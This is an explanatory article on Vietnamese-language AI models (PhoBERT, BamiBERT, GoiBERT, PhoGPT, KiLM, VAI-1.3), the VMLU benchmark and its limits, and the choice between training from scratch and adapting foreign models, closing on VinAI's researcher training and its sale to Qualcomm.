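# Vietnamese-language AI models and Vietnam's AI research community

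## The Vietnamese language and VinAI's PhoBERT and PhoGPT

Since 2020, companies and universities in Vietnam have built language models for Vietnamese, the national language. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict missing or next words or parts of words. VinAI, a research company that the conglomerate Vingroup set up in 2019, released the two best-known early models, PhoBERT and PhoGPT, both named after the noodle soup phở. Zalo, a messaging business within the internet company VNG, built a model called KiLM. Viettel, the state-owned telecommunications group, released VAI-1.3 in 2026. It has 120 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts.

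Before a model can process a text, a program cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a word, a syllable or part of one. Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict tokens in a very large body of text, and each wrong prediction changes the parameters slightly. In fine-tuning, they continue training the network on examples of the task they want, such as customer reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". PhoBERT is an encoder, which turns text into numbers for tasks such as classification but does not generate text. PhoGPT, KiLM and VAI-1.3 are generative models, which write text one token at a time.

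### Where a Vietnamese word ends

Written Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet with extra letters and accents, but its spaces separate syllables rather than words, so a computer cannot split it into words as easily as English. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Investigation of Part-Of-Speech Taggers for Vietnamese*, illustrate this with the five-syllable sentence "học sinh học sinh học", or "pupils study biology". It has three words: học_sinh (pupils), học (study) and sinh_học (biology). The pair "học sinh" occurs twice, first as a word and then as the verb "study" plus the first half of "biology". A dictionary cannot determine the correct division, because every syllable and every neighbouring pair in the sentence can be a word, which allows eight ways to divide it.

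Word segmentation means marking which syllables belong together, usually with an underscore. It is needed constantly because 85% of Vietnamese word types have at least two syllables, according to an estimate cited in *PhoBERT* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2020). *A Factoid Question Answering System for Vietnamese* (2018) uses the term "overlap ambiguity" for cases where a middle syllable could go with either neighbour. For example, "thuộc địa bàn" might begin with thuộc_địa, "colony", or end with địa_bàn, "area". In a combination ambiguity, two neighbouring syllables could be one word or two. Grammar helps less than in European languages because Vietnamese words never change their form. "Bàn" looks the same whether it is the noun "table" or the verb "discuss".

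PhoBERT relies on a program called RDRSegmenter, which *A Fast and Accurate Vietnamese Word Segmenter* (2017) introduced. It works by rules and exceptions. Where the existing rules segment a training sentence wrongly, the method adds a new rule that corrects the error, and it stores that rule as an exception to the old one. On a standard collection of Vietnamese sentences the program was both faster and more accurate than four earlier segmenters. Its lead author, Dat Quoc Nguyen, went on to lead the work on PhoBERT and PhoGPT. (Nguyen is the commonest Vietnamese surname, and several unrelated teams in this field carry it.)

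### PhoBERT

When Nguyen and Nguyen began work on PhoBERT, nearly every language model that covered Vietnamese used Vietnamese Wikipedia, about 1 GB of text, as its Vietnamese training data. The public models also used raw syllables as input, without marking which ones formed words. PhoBERT was an attempt to fix both problems.

PhoBERT's two developers collected 20 GB of text to train it. Wikipedia supplied 1 GB, and the other 19 GB came from a 50 GB news collection after they removed duplicates and near-duplicates. They used RDRSegmenter to split the text into about 145 million sentences and 3 billion words. They then applied byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, here 64,000 entries. This keeps common words whole while splitting rare ones into pieces. The average sentence contained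 24.4 of the resulting tokens.

PhoBERT was trained on masked-word prediction, in which some of the tokens in a passage are hidden and the network has to recover them from the text on both sides. If the middle token of "học_sinh học sinh_học" ("pupils study biology") is hidden, for instance, the network must predict "study" from "pupils" and "biology". The method comes from RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of Google's encoder BERT. RoBERTa varies which tokens it hides and drops BERT's second training task, predicting whether one sentence follows another.

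Nguyen and Nguyen trained PhoBERT in two sizes, "base" with 135 million parameters and "large" with 370 million, on passages of up to 256 tokens. Each size went through the whole text collection 40 times. PhoBERT became a standard model in Vietnam, but training it took little computing power. They trained base in three weeks and large in five, using four graphics processors.

They then fine-tuned PhoBERT separately for four tasks: labelling parts of speech, parsing (finding which word depends on which), recognising names of people and places, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They mainly compared it with XLM-R, a multilingual encoder whose training text included 137 GB of Vietnamese, about seven times as much as PhoBERT's. The scores are percentages.

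| Task and measure | PhoBERT base | PhoBERT large | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 96.7 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Parsing, words with the right link and label | 78.8 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| Names, F1 (balances misses and false alarms) | 93.6 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Inference, accuracy | 78.5 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 79.7 |

PhoBERT scored higher than the corresponding XLM-R model, base or large, in every row of the table, with far fewer parameters than XLM-R's 250 million and 560 million. Nguyen and Nguyen took this as confirmation that a model for one language beats a multilingual one. The evidence on inference is weaker than it appears in the table, though. The large models are only 0.3 points apart, and XLM-R large had reached 83.4% in another experiment, where its developers fine-tuned it on the same task in 15 languages at once. Nguyen and Nguyen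 mention that result but treat it as not comparable because they used only Vietnamese training data. That is fair as experimental design, but someone who just wanted the best inference model in 2020 would have picked XLM-R. The results on the other three tasks have a different limitation, because their datasets come with correct word boundaries, whereas in ordinary use RDRSegmenter has to supply the boundaries and makes some mistakes.

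These results are from 2020 and are now mostly of historical interest. They made PhoBERT the default and, with it, word segmentation a routine first step.

### Does a model need the word boundaries?

Not everyone accepts word segmentation. *Vietnamese Words Are Not Constructed from Syllables* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025), a conference paper from Ho Chi Minh City, notes that linguists disagree about what a Vietnamese word is. It gives the example "Hà Nội là thủ đô của Việt Nam" ("Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam"). An older school counts five words, treating Hà Nội, thủ đô and Việt Nam as one word each. Later linguists count eight, one per syllable, and treat the longer units as set phrases. If they are right, splitting the text at the spaces already yields words, and a segmenter is unnecessary.

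The three researchers trained four kinds of small network on eight Vietnamese tasks, once with segmented text and once without. Averaged over the networks, unsegmented text did better on six of the eight tasks, but some of this evidence is weak. The widest gap, three points on recognising constructive comments, comes from a single network whose score fell from 75.2 to 61.0 with segmentation, while the other three did slightly better with it. Each network also had only one training run, so small differences may be noise. The experiment supports the practical claim that developers can often skip segmentation with little loss in performance, but it doesn't establish which school of linguists is right.

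### BamiBERT

By then PhoBERT's limit of 256 tokens also looked dated. That is roughly ten sentences, too short for a contract or a long news article. VinAI had released a second version of the base model, trained on an additional 120 GB of web text but otherwise unchanged. The *PhoBERT* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, still lists a limit of 256 for this version, and its sample code includes a warning in capitals that the input must already be word-segmented. The page recommends the same segmenter that VinAI used in training, so anyone who builds on PhoBERT has to install and run a second program.

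In July 2026, a team with Dat Quoc Nguyen again as first author replied with *BamiBERT* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which describes an encoder named after the bánh mì sandwich. The team built it at Movian AI, the former VinAI unit that the US chipmaker Qualcomm bought in 2025. BamiBERT keeps BERT's "base" design of 12 layers and RoBERTa's masked-word training. The team trained it on 129 GB of text in 20 passes, and it accepts 2,048 tokens of raw text without a segmenter. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, comes from PhoGPT and has a vocabulary of only 20,481 entries. A model stores a row of parameters for each entry, so the smaller vocabulary makes BamiBERT, at 102 million parameters, lighter than PhoBERT base.

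The team compared BamiBERT with four other encoders of similar design, using 15 scores across eight datasets. BamiBERT came first on 11 scores, second on three and third on one. Its clearest gains over PhoBERT were three points on natural language inference and 5.5 on judging the sentiment of smartphone reviews. The other differences between the two were small. On UIT-VSFC, a collection of student feedback, BamiBERT led PhoBERT by 0.1 points in sorting comments by topic. In sorting them by sentiment, it trailed by 0.24 points on accuracy but led by 0.14 on F1. On the hotel reviews of UIT-ABSA, it was better at detecting which aspect of the hotel a guest was writing about, but worse at judging whether the guest liked that aspect (72.7 against PhoBERT's 73.7).

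The advantage looked smaller still when a different team, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), reran the comparison in *GoiBERT*. They tested BamiBERT against the second version of PhoBERT, the one with the extra 120 GB, and averaged three runs of each. The models were nearly equal, with BamiBERT at 80.65 and PhoBERT at 80.71 on the main score of each dataset, and 83.61 and 83.56 across all 15 scores. The gap on smartphone reviews shrank to 0.4 points, and BamiBERT now scored higher on hotel reviews. In recognising names in COVID-19 news, the second PhoBERT led by about one point, whereas BamiBERT had led the first PhoBERT by 0.7 points in its own paper. Tran and colleagues suggest that PhoBERT does well there because the segmenter marks word boundaries in its input, and these often coincide with the boundaries of names. Much of the gain in the BamiBERT paper therefore probably reflects the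 amount of training text.

That leaves convenience and input length. Most of these benchmarks hardly test length because they consist of reviews, comments and sentence pairs, but legal texts do test it. The *ViLegalBERT-ext* page on Hugging Face describes an encoder that its developer made by further training BamiBERT on 20.57 GB of Vietnamese legal text, partly to move from a limit of 256 tokens to 2,048.

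### Why small encoders are still in use

A model of 102 million parameters was still worth building in 2026, mostly because it cost less to run than the generative models that could do the same tasks on request. A shop that wants to filter spam out of a million reviews needs one label per review, quickly and cheaply, and an encoder computes each label in a single pass without generating text. Encoders also support generative models, for example by finding documents for them to draw on. Nguyen and colleagues put PhoBERT's downloads at over 200,000 a month in their 2026 paper, while no other encoder made only for Vietnamese reached 5,000. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole forty-to-one gap.

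GoiBERT, which Tran and colleagues released in October 2026, goes further in the same direction. It comes in 26-million- and 49-million-parameter versions and also takes raw text. It was trained by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The first of its two teachers, BamiBERT, splits text into exactly the same tokens as GoiBERT, so the training can compare the two networks' internal numbers layer by layer and push GoiBERT's towards BamiBERT's.

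The second teacher is CafeBERT, a Vietnamese adaptation of XLM-R with 559 million parameters. It is the most accurate of the group, but it splits text differently from the student, so the student can learn only from its final outputs. These are probabilities, such as "80% positive, 20% neutral", which carry more information than a single label. A large teacher tends to be overconfident about examples from its own training, so the team divided each training set into five parts and labeled each part using a copy of CafeBERT trained only on the other four. The team then trained the student on both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities.

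The larger GoiBERT averaged 81.1 over the eight datasets, slightly ahead of both BamiBERT and PhoBERT, and processed 4,827 sentences a second on a graphics processor, compared with BamiBERT's 2,397. The smaller GoiBERT averaged 80.0 and processed 8,285 sentences a second. Performance suffered most on natural language inference, where the larger GoiBERT scored 78.5, compared with 80.2 for BamiBERT and 86.2 for CafeBERT. The lead over BamiBERT deserves some caution because BamiBERT had no help from CafeBERT in this comparison. Tran and colleagues also disclose that they decided to build the larger model after seeing earlier test results, so its scores are somewhat less independent than they look. Neither issue affects the savings in speed and memory.

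### PhoGPT

VinAI's PhoBERT had supported the idea that a model for one language beats a multilingual one, but a 2023 experiment by other researchers pointed the other way. When they fine-tuned two models to follow Vietnamese instructions, the multilingual BLOOMZ did better than a model pre-trained only on Vietnamese. VinAI's move into generative models began with this conflict. In *PhoGPT*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the earlier idea still held for large models by training one similar in size to BLOOMZ from scratch, on text closely resembling the Vietnamese part of BLOOMZ's training data.

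The first PhoGPT, released in November 2023, had 7.5 billion parameters in 32 layers and a context of 2,048 tokens, the length of text it trained on at one time. Its training text came to 41 GB, nearly all of it news. Like other generative models, PhoGPT learned to predict each token from only the tokens before it, whereas PhoBERT uses the text on both sides of a missing token. VinAI added ALiBi, a technique that weakens the link between two tokens as the distance between them grows, which helps a model handle texts longer than those in its training. VinAI also used the tokenizer of BLOOM, the model behind BLOOMZ, so that it could add other languages later. BLOOM's vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, and at 4,096 numbers per entry it takes up around a billion of PhoGPT's parameters, much of it for languages that weren't in PhoGPT's training text.

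To turn the model into an assistant, the team fine-tuned it on 150,000 pairs of prompts and responses, many of them translated from English. About 40,000 of the prompts dealt with hate, offence, toxicity and safety. To test the model, the team translated 80 questions into Vietnamese by hand and gave them to it and five others. Three annotators scored the shuffled answers from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The other models were ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and four Vietnamese adaptations of foreign models: two sizes of Vietcuna, built on BLOOMZ, and two of URA-LLaMA, built on Meta's Llama 2.

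PhoGPT came close to ChatGPT on general, knowledge, common-sense and writing questions. It beat the four adaptations in every category except coding and mathematics, which its news-heavy training text hardly covered. The test had eighty questions, only about ten in each of eight categories, so the finer rankings mean little. The team left out the version of BLOOMZ already fine-tuned for instructions because it gave no informative answers under the test's settings. They could therefore compare PhoGPT with BLOOMZ only indirectly, through Vietcuna, so the experiment only partly solved the puzzle it was meant to address.

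In 2024 VinAI replaced this model with one half the size. Hugging Face lists the new model, PhoGPT-4B, with 3.7 billion parameters and a context length of 8,192 tokens, four times the earlier length. VinAI trained it from scratch on 102 billion tokens of Vietnamese and replaced the borrowed tokenizer with a Vietnamese one with 20,480 entries. BamiBERT later reused this tokenizer with one addition. For the chat version, VinAI fine-tuned the model on 70,000 instruction-response pairs and 290,000 conversations.

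The revised paper of March 2024 compares 11 models on a truthful question-answering test, which checks whether a model's answers are factually right. The team described the new PhoGPT as having "superior performance compared to previous open-source models". That claim and the near-parity with gpt-3.5-turbo are now out of date, because every model in those comparisons is at least two years old and far behind current ones. Users seem to have moved on too. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 925 downloads of the chat version over the previous month, less than 0.5% of PhoBERT's figure.

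## Whether to train from scratch, adapt a foreign model or use one as it is

VinAI trained PhoGPT from scratch, starting from random parameters rather than another model's. A cheaper option is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, and continue pre-training it on Vietnamese text. The cheapest is to train nothing and use a foreign product such as ChatGPT, as many ordinary users have done. Zalo has argued for training from scratch, and Viettel for adapting an open-weight model.

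### Zalo and KiLM

Zalo launched KiLM at the end of 2023. *KiLM*, an undated account on the company's website, describes fine-tuning an existing model as easier and faster. Zalo trained from scratch because it wanted control, with Vietnamese engineers running every part of the process and Vietnam becoming one of the few countries in Southeast Asia with its own model. A team that starts from random parameters chooses its own training text, tokenizer and network design, while a team that adapts an existing model inherits most of those choices.

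Zalo's engineers began on consumer graphics cards. They ordered eight DGX H100 servers, each with eight graphics processors, from the US chipmaker NVIDIA, but chips were scarce and the servers arrived in small batches. Good Vietnamese text was also scarce, so the team had to build and clean its own datasets. Zalo had planned for 18 months of training but had a 7-billion-parameter model after six. A 13-billion-parameter version followed in 2024 and is the newest in Zalo's account.

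Zalo uses KiLM in greeting cards and question-answering assistants. *Vietnamese Language Models and AI Sovereignty*, from the anonymous website toiyeu-ai, identifies KiLM as the basis of Zalo's voice assistant, Kiki. A related assistant, Kiki Info, runs inside the Zalo messaging app, which has nearly 80 million users. People asked Kiki Info almost 500,000 questions in its first week, according to *10 nền tảng AI phổ biến tại Việt Nam* (2026), a 24h news article on the ten most popular AI tools in Vietnam. In September 2025 Zalo added help with official matters such as land, marriage and driving licences, and over 500,000 people used it within four months. Zalo's reach probably explains much of this use, since people who already had the app didn't need to install anything.

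### VMLU and what KiLM's rank means

Zalo bases its claims about KiLM's quality on a set of tests called VMLU (Vietnamese Multitask Language Understanding). Zalo AI introduced the tests with the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology in November 2023, according to Zalo's *A Comprehensive Vietnamese evaluation benchmark for Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Zalo says the larger KiLM scored above OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 and just below Llama-3-70B, a Meta model more than five times its size.

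The main part of VMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 10,880 questions in 58 subjects, from primary school to professional level (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *VMLU Benchmarks*). The questions come from school-leaving exams, university tests and qualifying exams for groups such as tax officials. One of the easiest asks which is not a property of high-quality glass: transparency, durability, resistance to heat and cold, or flammability. A university-level question asks for the definition of pharmacodynamics. A program checks the model's chosen letter against the correct one, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Most questions have about four options, so guessing scores roughly 25%.

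Three smaller parts of VMLU test reading comprehension (3,310 questions), reasoning over a passage (3,090) and conversation (210 dialogues). Models answer these in their own words, so a program cannot grade them by matching letters, and Bui and colleagues used other language models as judges. On a sample of 1,405 reasoning questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judges 96.9% of the time. The team had trouble getting model and human judges to agree on the conversations. A single "VMLU score" normally refers to the multiple-choice exam.

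Zalo's KiLM did very well on a test that Zalo helped to write. Because Zalo chose the subjects and the format, it knew better than its competitors what to train for. This does not show that it trained KiLM on the answers, and a 13-billion-parameter model that keeps up with GPT-4 on Vietnamese exams has learned a good deal of the curriculum. Others could also tune their models to the test. Zalo counts 3,729 evaluations in the first year and 155 people and organisations that submitted results, or about 24 evaluations each. Testing 24 versions of a model and publishing only the best result inflates the score. Many of the questions were also freely available online, so they may have been in a model's training text.

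Zalo says its 7-billion-parameter KiLM reached 150% of the performance of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. In early 2024 the VMLU leaderboard listed ChatGPT at 46.4, GPT-4 at 65.5 and, from April, Llama-3-70B at 66.4. At 150% of ChatGPT's score, the small KiLM would score 69.6, above Llama-3-70B, yet Zalo ranks the later and larger KiLM below Llama-3-70B. The 150% figure presumably comes from a different version of the test or of GPT-3.5.

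Bui and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-4o at 78.3 and Qwen2.5-72B at 74.2, both well above the roughly 66 implied by KiLM's place on the 2024 leaderboard. These scores show how quickly the ranking became outdated. The paper can't be used to check the ranking itself, because it gives no score for KiLM or any other Vietnamese-built model.

### Viettel and VAI-1.3

Viettel also talks about mastery, but it does not think mastery requires training a model from scratch. Nguyen Manh Quy, the director of its AI centre, argued in May 2026 that countries which master "models, data, and training capabilities" will gain a strategic advantage (Viettel AI, *Viettel Trains 120-Billion-Parameter Vietnamese Sovereign AI Model*, 2026). "Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country can run and control for itself. Viettel adapted its model, VT-Super-120B-A12B, from NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super. In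 July Viettel AI (2026) announced a version it was developing jointly with NVIDIA staff, and on 3 December the two companies published a research report on VAI-1.3, with 30 authors between them.

The base model has 120 billion parameters but uses only about 12 billion for each token. NVIDIA built it as a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many separate sub-networks ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can store far more than a 12-billion-parameter one while needing about as much arithmetic per token. It also combines two kinds of layer, as the full title of *Nemotron 3 Super* indicates. Transformer layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, while Mamba layers keep a running summary of fixed size, so long documents take less computation to process.

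Viettel began with continued pre-training, which risks catastrophic forgetting. Each update that improves the network's predictions of Vietnamese also shifts parameters that it uses for English, mathematics or code, and after enough updates those skills decay. *Việt Nam chính thức có một mô hình AI vượt Mỹ*, an article by Đại Phú (2026) for the business news site CafeF, reports that Viettel trained on about 100 billion tokens, of which 60% were Vietnamese. The other 40% were multilingual text, mathematics, code and reasoning, included to preserve the network's existing skills. The Vietnamese text across all stages included news, books, teaching materials, laws and administrative documents. It came to more than 80 billion tokens counting repeats, so about 20 billion of those must belong to later stages.

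Viettel then fine-tuned the model on about 10.7 million examples. It also raised the length of the training texts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, enough for a thick legal file. At a later stage, it used Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model with about 550 billion parameters, as a teacher, an approach broadly similar to GoiBERT's training with CafeBERT.

The research team compared the result with four open-weight models of similar size. Đại Phú reports these scores for three of them:

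| Test | VAI-1.3 | Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | GPT-OSS (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMLU, Vietnamese exams | 85.47 | 84.71 | 76.56 | 74.81 |
| AIME-25, competition mathematics | 93.33 | 86.67 | 80.00 | 76.67 |
| Tau2-Airline, multi-step customer service with software tools | 78 | 66 | 50 | 46 |

The fourth was SEA-LION-v4.8, the model most closely related to VAI-1.3, but unfortunately Đại Phú gives no figures for it. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes another adaptation of Nemotron 3 Super, for Southeast Asian languages in general, with more emphasis on question-answer pairs, worked reasoning and translations than on ordinary web text.

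VAI-1.3 also came first on MMLU-Pro (84.43), a test of general knowledge and reasoning; LongBench-V2 (66.85), which uses long documents; and a Vietnamese safety test. The team put these six results at the front of its report. Some rivals did better in programming and advanced scientific reasoning.

Several of the leads are small. VAI-1.3 solved 28 of the 30 AIME-25 problems and Qwen3.5 solved 26. On Tau2-Airline, VAI-1.3 completed 39 of the 50 tasks and Qwen3.5 completed 33. Differences of that size could easily be luck if each model had only one run. VAI-1.3's lead over Nemotron 3 Super is harder to attribute to luck, at 8.9 points on VMLU and 28 points on Tau2-Airline, and VAI-1.3 also beat Nemotron on six general tests in English. Viettel's adaptation clearly worked, without the forgetting that the team had feared.

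The reason it worked so well is less clear. The 13-point gain in competition mathematics is much more likely to have come from the mathematics and reasoning data and the 550-billion-parameter teacher than from Vietnamese newspapers and laws. The same data and teacher would probably have helped an adaptation to Thai or Indonesian just as much.

### Using a foreign model as it is

The four rivals do not include the closed models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which most people in Vietnam would compare VAI-1.3 with. In a survey by the research firm Decision Lab for the last quarter of 2025, reported by 24h in March 2026, 66% used ChatGPT, 50% Google's Gemini and 24% Meta AI. Kiki Info was also in the top ten. Respondents could name several tools, since the shares add up to more than 100%. 24h does not give the sample size, explain how Decision Lab found its respondents, or make clear whether the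 percentages refer to all consumers or only AI users. The order of the tools is probably reliable, but the exact shares are less so.

Language doesn't seem to put these users off. Google (2026) announced in July that Vietnam had the region's highest rate of local-language use in the Gemini app. It also said that Gemini ranked first for Southeast Asian languages on SEA-HELM, a set of tests from the research programme AI Singapore. Google was promoting its own product, but Vân Anh (2026), who supports Vietnamese models, also grants that many foreign tools already answer fairly well in Vietnamese. In *Model AI của người Việt có ý nghĩa gì?* ("What is the point of AI models by Vietnamese people?"), she argues that Vietnamese developers can shape and control their own model, and fit it to the country's data, procedures and habits.

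### What a given budget buys

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed for training as 6 × active parameters × tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The figures below are rough estimates based on published model sizes and token counts, and do not come from VinAI or Viettel.

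- PhoGPT-4B: 6 × 3.7 billion × 102 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ operations for one pass through its text, or 4.5 × 10²¹ if VinAI made two passes.
- VAI-1.3, continued pre-training only: 6 × 12 billion × 100 billion = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations.

Viettel's first stage therefore took between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much computing as PhoGPT. Neither amount is large today. Viettel operates 22 of NVIDIA's DGX B200 systems, with a combined peak of up to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to VOV's *Viettel partners with NVIDIA to build sovereign AI ecosystem*. Even at a tenth of that speed, the systems could perform 7.2 × 10²¹ operations in about 13 hours. Fine-tuning, the large teacher and failed experiments took more computing, and preparing the data may well have cost more than any of them.

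The two companies had budgets of the same order but got very different models. VinAI trained its network from scratch, and the first and larger PhoGPT scored 24.0 on the VMLU leaderboard, no better than guessing. Viettel started from an NVIDIA network, and NVIDIA's own finished version of it already scored 76.56. Training methods improved in the two years between the models, so this is not a clean experiment, but the main difference is that NVIDIA had already paid for the expensive part of the training. Its work on a successor gives some idea of the scale. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single stage in which NVIDIA trained the new model on 1 trillion tokens with a larger model as teacher, ten times as many tokens as Viettel used in its continued pre-training.

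Zalo's decision to train from scratch looked more reasonable at the time. The base limits how good an adapted model can be, and the open-weight bases of 2023 handled Vietnamese poorly. VinaLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter Vietnamese adaptation of Meta's Llama 2, scored 30.6 on VMLU in January 2024. ViGPT, which another Vingroup company trained from scratch with only 1.6 billion parameters, scored 42.3. The bases have since improved so much that adapting one, as Viettel does, is now the better choice on quality for a given budget.

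### Dependence on the supplier

Control is the stronger part of Zalo's case. Viettel can keep running VAI-1.3 whatever NVIDIA does, because it has its own copy of the parameters. NVIDIA has also released some of the data behind Nemotron 3 Super, so Viettel can examine part of what its base model learned from. But Viettel depends on NVIDIA for future versions. Viettel AI's *Viettel Pioneers Sovereign AI With NVIDIA* sets out a plan to adopt new generations of Nemotron as NVIDIA releases them. Nemotron 3.5 Super appeared in October 2026, two months before the VAI-1.3 report, so Viettel already has to decide whether to repeat its work. NVIDIA gave the new model a special stage of pre-training in Indian languages but no such stage for Vietnamese, and Viettel has little influence over such decisions.

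It could change suppliers, though. Its Vietnamese text and many of its fine-tuning examples would be just as useful with another base model, and continued pre-training takes little computing time. Another part of the group, Viettel Solutions, has already adapted Meta's Llama 3 to make *Llama3-ViettelSolutions-8B*, although NVIDIA funded that work too. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in these projects because it sells more hardware when a country decides it needs its own model.

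Training from scratch wouldn't end the reliance on NVIDIA either, as Zalo learned while it waited for its servers. People who use ChatGPT are more exposed than either company, because OpenAI can change the model, the price or the terms of access at any time, and they have no copy of the model to use instead.

### Whether 0.76 points justify a national model

VAI-1.3 leads Qwen3.5 on VMLU by 0.76 points, or about 83 of 10,880 questions. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in use. When Bui and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, its score rose from 74.0 to 78.3, so changing the prompt can move a score by more than five times that lead. If exam scores were the only consideration, Vietnam could use Qwen3.5 as it is.

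Confidentiality is a reason to host a model locally, but not to build a national one. A ministry that does not want to send its files to OpenAI or Google could run Qwen3.5 or the original Nemotron on servers in Vietnam without further training.

The more serious arguments concern specialised work and skills. In September 2026 Viettel was testing a legal model, VAI-LEGAL-1.3, with over 1,000 users, who could use it to look up regulations and draft contracts. Viettel AI's *Viettel Advances Legal AI Product With a Specialized Model* (2026) calls the internal results highly positive but gives no scores. The most relevant comparison would be with Qwen3.5 connected to the same legal database, because a model can read a statute supplied in its prompt without having trained on it. V-Bench, a newer Vietnamese benchmark, may help settle such questions. It includes tasks that require a model to plan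 and carry out several steps, and VOV, the state broadcaster, reported first results for 15 models.

Việt Nam News' *Developing AI capabilities suited to Việt Nam's needs* (2026) argues that AI becomes a national capability only if the country can develop, adjust, evaluate and operate suitable models itself. VAI-1.3 is decent evidence that Viettel's engineers can do this, at least when working with NVIDIA's staff, and their experience will remain useful after the model is obsolete. Building these skills justifies having a team that can adapt whichever base model is best at the time, and perhaps a second team to compete with it. The government's draft AI strategy aims for five Vietnamese-language models by 2030, according to Việt Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030* (2026). The fourth and fifth would probably add little if all five were adapted from the same few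 foreign models.

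## VinAI's sale to Qualcomm and where Vietnam's researchers work

Even adapting a foreign model takes people who know how to train one, and from 2019 VinAI was the best-known place in Vietnam to learn how. Its founding director, Hung Bui, had gone to Curtin University in Australia on a scholarship in the early 1990s, earned a doctorate and spent most of the next two decades in Silicon Valley, ending at Google DeepMind. Mai writes in *Bui Hai Hung from Google DeepMind to VinAI Research* that Bui took the job after meeting Vingroup's chairman, Pham Nhat Vuong, and said he was coming home to "struggle, not to retire". Bui thought Vietnam had plenty of talented people who, like him, had built their careers by accident, and he wanted an organised way to find and train them.

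### A laboratory that prepared people to leave

That became VinAI's residency, a two-year programme for recent graduates and students close to graduating. Residents worked on every part of a research project, starting with the idea. Vingroup also bought a supercomputer, an NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD. In *Asia's Rising Star*, a post on NVIDIA's own blog, Merritt called it the most powerful in the region.

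Apart from papers, the programme mainly produced doctoral students for foreign universities. VinAI's *AI Residency Program* page lists 110 residents, over 150 papers at leading conferences, 56 PhD students and 119 PhD scholarships. In January 2024, VinAI (2024) reported over 120 residents, 97 of whom had won scholarships. The page may list more scholarships than students because one person can receive several offers, but its 56 PhD students are hard to reconcile with the 97 scholarship winners. Depending on which figures are right, between half and four-fifths of the residents were heading for a doctorate. One of them, Nguyen Vu Thien Trang, spent three years at VinAI before leaving in 2025 for Carnegie Mellon University with a scholarship worth almost $420,000 (Phuong, 2025, *Hanoi woman wins $420,000 scholarship for AI PhD at Carnegie Mellon*).

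Lao Dong's *VinAI and the residence program to attract talent to Vietnam* presents the same programme as a way to bring talent in. This is partly right, since some residents would otherwise have gone abroad straight after their first degree, and VinAI got two or three years of research from them. Whether Vietnam gains in the long run depends on how many return, which VinAI's figures don't cover.

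VinAI also ran a seminar series to connect researchers in Vietnam and the rest of Southeast Asia with those elsewhere. Speakers had to have a doctorate or be working towards one, and to have recently published at a leading venue. Between January and early July 2024, speakers came from the Australian National University, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Adelaide and Google DeepMind.

### Dataset Diffusion

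VinAI worked on images as much as on language. For example, a VinAI team presented *Dataset Diffusion* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2023) at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper deals with semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a picture as "dog", "sofa" and so on. Training a network to do this normally requires people to trace thousands of objects by hand. The team instead used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce both the pictures and the labels.

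The method begins with a caption, to which the team adds the names of the objects it wants labelled, because a caption may say "puppy" where the label is "dog". While Stable Diffusion draws the picture, it calculates how strongly each patch depends on each word of the prompt. These numbers, called cross-attention, give a blurry map of where the dog is. Stable Diffusion also calculates how closely each patch is related to every other patch, which is called self-attention. If *C* is the blurry map and *S* the table of relations between patches, the team computes

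refined map = *S*^τ × *C*

where τ is a small whole number. Each multiplication by *S* spreads the "dog" score from patches that already have it to patches that resemble them, until it covers most of the animal. Every pixel then gets the label with the highest score. Where the scores are uncertain, usually around the edges, the team tells the new network to ignore the pixel during training.

A network trained on these artificial examples did better on real photographs than one trained with a competing method from the same year. Real photographs with hand-drawn labels still made better training data, but they require more human labour.

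Other VinAI work was closer to what a phone chip maker would want. SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm acquires MovianAI to bolster its AI capabilities* (2025) describes a VinAI technique that uses an existing image generator to train a smaller one that can do the same job on less hardware.

### Where the "top 20" claim comes from

VinAI described itself as "a global top 20 AI research-based company", based on a ranking by Thundermark Capital, a technology venture capital firm. According to ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019), the firm's managing partner, Gleb Chuvpilo, compiled an earlier edition by counting papers at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

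VinAI ranked 20th among companies in Thundermark's 2022 ranking, according to Doanh nghiep Hoi nhap's *VinAI is the only representation of Vietnam among the world's top 20* (2022). Thundermark scored 3,523 papers, 1,184 from ICML and 2,339 from NeurIPS, and divided the credit for each among the contributing institutions. Vietnam received 5 points, ranking 26th among countries, and VinAI accounted for 4.5 of them. The article appeared in July 2022, months before that year's NeurIPS, so the NeurIPS papers must date from 2021 at the latest.

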